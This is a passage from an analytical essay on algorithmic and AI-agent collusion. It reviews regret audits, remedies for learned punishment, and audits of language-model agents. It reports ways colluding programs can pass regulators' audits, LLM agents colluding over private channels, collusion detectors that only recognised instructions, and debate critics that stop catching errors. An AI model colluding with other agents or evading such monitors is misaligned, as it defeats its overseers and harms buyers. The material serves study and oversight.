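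External regret would be too weak a standard here too. In one of their examples, each buyer values two products at random between 0 and 1. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 and can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as seller 2. It earns about 0.178 per buyer, and no single price would earn more than about 0.177, so it has no external regret. But replacing the 0.66 price with 0.60 would raise its profit to 0.191, so it does have calibrated regret.

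### What a regret audit can miss

A seller's best price depends on its cost, which the regulator may not know. The audit therefore passes a seller if any plausible cost would make its regret low. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with two memoryless Q-learning programs whose costs were 0.1 and 0.2. The programs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At seller 1's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. If the regulator thought a cost of 0.3 was plausible, the estimate fell to about 0.003 and the seller passed.

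A perfect cartel can pass in the same way. In the logit market, a competitive firm with a cost of about 1.53 instead of 1 would charge exactly the monopoly price if its rival did. Hartline and colleagues therefore recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in each market. Suppliers of pricing software could also be required to log the costs that sellers enter.

Fast retaliation creates another gap, which Hartline and colleagues do not discuss. Their model assumes that sellers choose prices simultaneously in each round. If a round in the data lasts a day but rivals respond within minutes, the sales recorded after a price cut already include the effect of their response. The cut then looks unprofitable, and a seller deterred by the threat of retaliation appears to have no regret. This could hide both a fast cartel and the slow firm's side of the coercion Brown and MacKay describe.

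The auditor also has to estimate how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. In the 2024 version, the seller must charge every price with some probability. If it charges a price in 5 percent of rounds, the auditor multiplies its sales in those rounds by 20 and counts zero in all the others, which gives the right average. The 2025 version drops this requirement. For a price the seller never charges, the auditor assumes the same sales as at the next lower price the seller does charge, or sales to the whole market if the seller charges no lower price. This is meant to make regret look high, so that the seller has to provide the evidence to clear itself.

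Reliable estimates can require a great deal of data. Suppose a seller chooses among ten prices, the highest being 1, and charges each at least 5 percent of the time. To distinguish a regret of 0.01 from 0.02 with 95 percent confidence, the 2025 formula requires about 7.3 billion rounds, or 230 years at one round per second. That figure is a worst-case guarantee, but the simulations produced useful estimates from a million rounds. Even so, the audit suits busy online markets better than petrol stations.

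The table compares the two proposals for different sources of high prices:

| Source of high prices | Harrington's test | Regret audit |
|---|---|---|
| Learned punishment | Should flag it | Flags it, unless a higher cost is plausible or rivals respond within a round |
| Too little exploration | Passes it, unless a default response resembles punishment | Flags it, unless a higher cost is plausible |
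| Coupled learning without memory | Passes it | Flags it, unless a higher cost is plausible |
| Coercion by a faster firm | Could flag the fast firm | Depends on the length of a round |

### Whether a learning failure should be unlawful

Spurious collusion harms buyers as much as genuine collusion, because they pay the same high price. An exemption for learning failures would also be easy to abuse. A firm could choose software that rarely tries low prices, then blame poor programming for the result. Since the available tests often can't separate the two kinds of collusion, many firms whose programs really do collude might use this defence to escape liability.

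Hartline and colleagues accept that their audit would fail sellers that merely optimise badly. They think this is reasonable because good algorithms are readily available and a profit-seeking firm has no legitimate reason to use a bad one. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) likewise proposes that regulators require pricing algorithms to have vanishing calibrated regret, which would make competent optimisation a legal duty.

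It would be strange to enforce that duty with the penalties for price-fixing. The firm has not agreed to anything, its program does not respond to its rivals, and its supposed offence is earning less than it could. Harrington stresses that the main purpose of competition law is to deter collusion, and that the law cannot deter managers who don't know when they are breaking it. A manager can recognise an invitation to fix prices, but not an outdated number in a table of estimates. A regret test could also penalise low prices. A new shop that sells cheaply to attract regular customers gives up profit today, so it also has regret, unless the regulator thinks its costs might be lower than they are.

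Assad and colleagues argue that high prices caused by poor learning would be temporary, because a better program or a person would soon notice the chance to undercut. This is plausible where new sellers can enter easily, but less so where a few firms use similar software, because a firm earning more than competitive profits has little reason to suspect that its program is making a mistake.

Before penalizing a firm that fails an audit, a regulator could warn it and identify the price cut that appears profitable. The firm could not then claim that it didn't know about the cut. If the high price came from a learning failure, the firm could earn more by complying. If the firm expected retaliation, it would have a reason to refuse. Refusal would therefore be some evidence of genuine collusion, though a firm with higher costs than the regulator assumed would also refuse.

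Online marketplaces can act against algorithmic collusion without settling the legal question. In simulations by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, summarised by Assad and colleagues, a platform could reduce such collusion by showing price-cutting sellers to more customers, and some policies that helped buyers also raised the platform's profit. Extra customers make a price cut more rewarding, so sellers must place more weight on future profits for the threat of retaliation to deter it. The extra customers also make it easier for a program that has underestimated the profit from low prices to correct its estimate.

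## What each explanation means for overseeing AI agents

An authority that uses the regret audit of Hartline and colleagues can object to a high price without knowing what caused it. People who oversee AI agents have to predict what the agents will do when something changes, such as when they get a new partner or a better model. That depends on why the agents stopped competing, so overseers need to know the cause.

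### Two ways to be wrong

Overseers may mistake failed learning for cooperation. Lee's Gemini agents, for example, froze their prices at 3.00 and described this as cooperation. An overseer who believed them would expect the price to last, since a firm that undercut the others would presumably end up worse off. In fact, undercutting would have been very profitable, so a single firm with a better model could have ended the arrangement. Buyers would have welcomed that, but if the agents had been sharing a fishery, the overseer would have been relying on their restraint when nothing deterred them from overfishing.

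Overseers may also mistake cooperation for failed learning. Suppose a supervisor sees the trading programs of Dou and colleagues placing small orders in a market with little noise, assumes they should trade more, and makes one program place a larger order. In the simulations, both programs then placed larger orders and earned less. The supervisor would probably conclude that the correction was wrong and undo it, and the small orders would return.

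Pricing programs can mislead an overseer in both ways. In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, a one-period price cut usually lost money, so an owner who tried one would probably go back to the high price. Yet most of the same programs undercut a new partner that was ready to cooperate, so their restraint with one partner did not predict how they would behave with another.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

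*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' goals overlap. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together. In one experiment, one language model was trained to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles and another to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Conflict happens when agents' goals only partly overlap and they reach an outcome that could be better for some of them without being worse for any. Collusion happens when agents cooperate in ways people don't want.

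Hammond and colleagues treat failures caused by incompetence separately, as risk factors. This makes spurious collusion hard to classify, because it looks like collusion but is caused by incompetence. They report that margins at German petrol stations in two-station markets rose by 28 percent after the stations adopted pricing software, and say this strongly suggests that the programs adapted their strategies to collude. But one would expect the same rise if the two programs had got stuck at a high price.

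The cause of high prices affects what will happen to them as agents improve. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse. High prices from failed learning should be more like miscoordination and become less of a problem, since a better learner will find the profitable price cut. High prices from learned punishment could become more common, because a better learner is better at working out how to punish.

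### Remedies for failed learning

Agents that have missed a profitable action need to try it again or learn about it another way. The evidence is strongest for changing the learning rule. When Asker and colleagues let memoryless programs update their estimates for every price, all 100 runs became competitive. More exploration can also work, but in Banchio and Mantegazza's model, ruling out coupling can take far more exploration than programs normally use.

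Whether agents cooperate also depends on how they explore. In *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024), Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan studied bandit algorithms, which estimate what each action earns using only their own past results. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two algorithms that always keep some randomness never cooperate in the long run. Algorithms whose randomness fades sometimes do, and two identical algorithms with no randomness always do.

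The reason is how often the programs make the same choice at the same time. Take the market with profits of 3, 5, 1 and 0 again. If a program's rival matches its choice in a share s of periods, whichever price it picks, the average profits it records are

high price: 3s

low price: s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s.

The high price looks better when s is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. If the rival's choice does not depend on the program's, the low price always looks better.

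Firms would not want the algorithms that reliably compete. Douglas and colleagues point out that permanent randomness costs a firm money, since the program never stops making choices that are worse by its own estimates. A firm would probably use such an algorithm only if required to.

Better learning can also backfire. In the 2023 experiments by Calvano and colleagues, the random exploration that taught memoryless programs to compete also let patient programs with a memory learn to punish. An overseer who fixes a learning failure therefore has to retest the agents.

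A market operator could help programs learn by publishing enough information for them to work out what their other choices would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that sufficient feedback removes spontaneous coupling. But the same information may reveal who undercut whom, which a program with a memory needs to know to punish undercutting.

### Changing partners and timing

Where coupling keeps prices high, breaking up the pairs should help, as reshuffling did in the experiment by Arslan and colleagues. The changes need not be frequent. In an exploratory test with plain Q-learners, a one-in-four chance of rematching after each episode had about the same effect as rematching every time. Episodes averaged 50 rounds, so pairs changed about once every 200 rounds.

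When Arslan and colleagues gave trained agents from fixed pairs a new partner, the profit gain fell by 0.33 if the agents could see their rival's prices, but by only 0.02 if they could not. Agents that cannot see their rival's prices charge a high price whoever they face. So if a platform waits until prices are high, swapping partners may have no effect unless the agents are still learning. Even where a swap works, the effect may be temporary, since the 2020 programs rebuilt most of their profits with new partners.

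Arslan and colleagues do not claim that rematching is an effective or costless remedy. They did not model its costs, and its benefit shrank with longer training when agents could see their rivals' prices. Rematching also requires someone to assign partners, which may be possible in an online marketplace but not among petrol stations on a street.

Staggered updates are another way to address coupling, since they made memoryless programs compete in the 2026 experiments by Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos. They don't solve the problem for programs that have memory and can see a rival's current price, because those programs still learned to punish.

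### Remedies for learned punishment

If agents have learned not to compete because other agents retaliate, more experience of retaliation won't make them compete. An overseer has to make it more difficult for agents to retaliate or protect the agents that do compete.

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, tried to do both by changing how Q-learning programs learn. Their method, CURB, compares the prices a program charges after its rival has cooperated with those it charges after its rival has defected. The total variation distance between the two is

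TV = ½ · Σ | P(price after defection) − P(price after cooperation) |,

where the sum runs over all prices. It is 0 if the program ignores what its rival did and 1 if it never charges the same price in both cases. CURB subtracts λ × TV from the program's reward, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

In the 15-price market, a λ of 0.05 made little difference, 0.1 reduced collusion somewhat, and 0.2 nearly eliminated it when combined with a second measure. This fits the size of the gain from collusion, since each firm earns an extra 0.1146 per period by moving from the static Nash price to the monopoly price. Once λ exceeds 0.1146, a program that always punishes loses more to the penalty than this gain.

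The second measure is necessary because the penalty alone only partly worked. It discourages punishment, but two programs that always charge the monopoly price, whatever the other does, pay no penalty. The remedy could thus turn genuine collusion into the spurious kind. Sivachandran and Paleja therefore also feed the programs artificial experiences in which a price cut goes unpunished. These had almost no effect by themselves, but the combination brought prices down to the competitive level:

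| Training | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.81 | 1.82 | 0.88 |
| Platform favours the seller with the lower price | 1.45 | 1.72 | 0.07 |
| Platform also takes past prices into account | 1.52 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| CURB, λ = 0.2 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.003 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the platform rules, because Sivachandran and Paleja trained programs under those rules and then tested them in an ordinary market without the rules. A real platform would keep its rules in force. However, simple rules of this kind can limit buyers to a single seller. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) reports better results from a platform that uses reinforcement learning to design its rules.

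The proof that CURB removes punishment covers only two agents, although a λ of 0.5 also worked with three in simulations. The version used in the experiments counts any price below a rival's recent median as a defection, so it can penalise a seller for ordinary competition, such as matching a discount. A firm that profits from collusion also has no reason to install CURB.

Hiding rivals' prices does not always prevent high prices, though it looks simpler because a program cannot punish a cut it cannot detect. According to Douglas and colleagues, Brown and MacKay recommended in 2023 that regulators prohibit algorithms that base their prices on those of competitors. But bandit algorithms can end up at high prices without this information, as the fixed pairs did in the experiment by Arslan and colleagues. Hiding prices may even make high prices more persistent, because programs that cannot see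 their rivals' prices may keep their own high with new partners, as those of Eschenbaum and colleagues did.

### Repairing the game

If the reward in the code gives agents no incentive to compete, more exploration will only reinforce their peaceful behavior. Getting them to compete requires changing the reward, as Tampuu and colleagues did between the cooperative and competitive versions of Pong in their experiments.

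Those were separate training runs. Agents that have already learned from a faulty reward keep their old estimates after a programmer corrects the code, so they need retraining too. The correction can also be too small, as with Fanti's 100-point reward for a kill.

### When people want agents to cooperate

Hammond and colleagues describe a benchmark called GovSim, in which groups of language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time. If a developer builds agents that succeed every time, those agents may have learned to limit their catch and to act against anyone who takes too much, or they may never have discovered that they could take more.

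The difference matters when a cooperating agent meets an exploiter. In the game with profits of 3, 5, 1 and 0, two cooperating agents each earn 300 over 100 rounds. Against an agent that always defects, one that always cooperates earns nothing and the exploiter earns 500. A tit-for-tat agent is exploited only in the first round, so it earns 99 and holds the exploiter to 104, far less than the 300 the exploiter would have earned by cooperating. Both kinds of cooperator get the same perfect score in a test that pairs them only with each other.

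Developers who want cooperation therefore need the same tests as investigators who suspect collusion. If an agent's best-response gain against its partner is zero, it has no incentive to stop cooperating, which hurts buyers in a cartel case but helps protect the fishery.

### Critics that stop objecting

Some methods for making AI safe depend on agents competing. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue about questions that are too hard for people to judge unaided. A human decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and only one can win. In one example, Bob recommends a holiday in Bali, and Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks.

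Irving and colleagues hope that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy. But they worry that unstable training could lead agents to "learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty," and then lose to a dishonest opponent. If one agent doesn't challenge another's claim, the claim may be true, or the agent may have lost the ability to check it.

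A truce between the debaters is a less likely explanation, because one agent's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues argue that this holds even if the agents remember earlier debates. A truce could become more likely if the agents also shared a goal, and Hammond and colleagues list debate among the safety methods that collusion could undermine.

An overseer can plant errors to test whether a quiet critic still catches them. Irving and colleagues describe a suitable task, in which Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some limit. If the answer is wrong, Bob says which half of the range Alice has miscounted, and they repeat this until a single number is left for the judge to check. With a limit of about a million, that takes 20 steps. A critic that picks the miscounted half 99.9 percent of the time exposes the error in 98 percent of debates. At 95 percent accuracy per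 step, it does so in only 36 percent. Overseers should run such tests throughout training, since a critic that passed early on may have lost the skill by the end. Keeping some dishonest opponents in the training population would continue to reward the critic for catching errors.

### Auditing groups of language models

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, audited groups of language-model agents that were supposed to cooperate on tasks such as scheduling meetings, assigning software jobs and transferring hospital patients. The rewards in these tasks are simple enough to calculate how much each agent could have gained by acting differently, which is its regret. To look for collusion, the researchers gave two agents a private channel and measured

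coalition advantage = (average regret of the other agents) − (average regret of the pair).

Another language model read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5.

When nobody told the agents to collude, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but the rating rose by a point or more in only two. When the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward, both measures rose in 15 of the 19. Nakamura and colleagues also found "collusion on paper," where agents planned to collude but then often chose actions that weren't collusive. An audit of messages alone would overstate collusion in those cases and understate it in others.

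The first result is weaker than it sounds. If the private channel had no effect and each model's score was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 of the 19 scores would rise about a third of the time. A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to coordinate innocently. In a sample message, one agent wrote, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!" Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication.

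Audits need suitable comparison groups for the same reason. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) examined detectors that look for collusion in a model's internal activity. In the tests where these detectors had seemed almost perfect, every colluding agent had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had. When Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused, the published detectors could barely tell them from the colluders, because the detectors had mostly learned to recognise the instruction.

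### What to record before claiming that agents cooperate

The tests compared earlier can separate the explanations only if a developer keeps the right records. These should include:

1. The reward in the code and the objective it was meant to serve, with a check that each action has its intended effect.
2. What each agent could see and remember, how it explored, and how often it tried to compete late in training.
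3. Whether partners stayed together and acted at the same time during training.
4. The results of every training run, including those in which the agents did not cooperate.
5. Evidence that the agents can compete, such as their behaviour in a version of the task where cooperation makes no sense.
6. The response when each frozen agent in turn is forced to deviate, for one period and for longer, compared with an undisturbed copy. The deviations should include unusually cooperative actions.
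7. Each agent's best-response gain against its actual partners, with the gain from simple, permanent defection listed separately.
8. Results with partners from other training runs, with exploiters, and with partners that cooperate but punish defection.
9. What happens when learning resumes, or when a more capable agent replaces one of the group.
10. For language models, the exact model version and prompts, along with the agents' messages, notes and actions. The comparison runs should include agents that received the same instructions and behaved differently.
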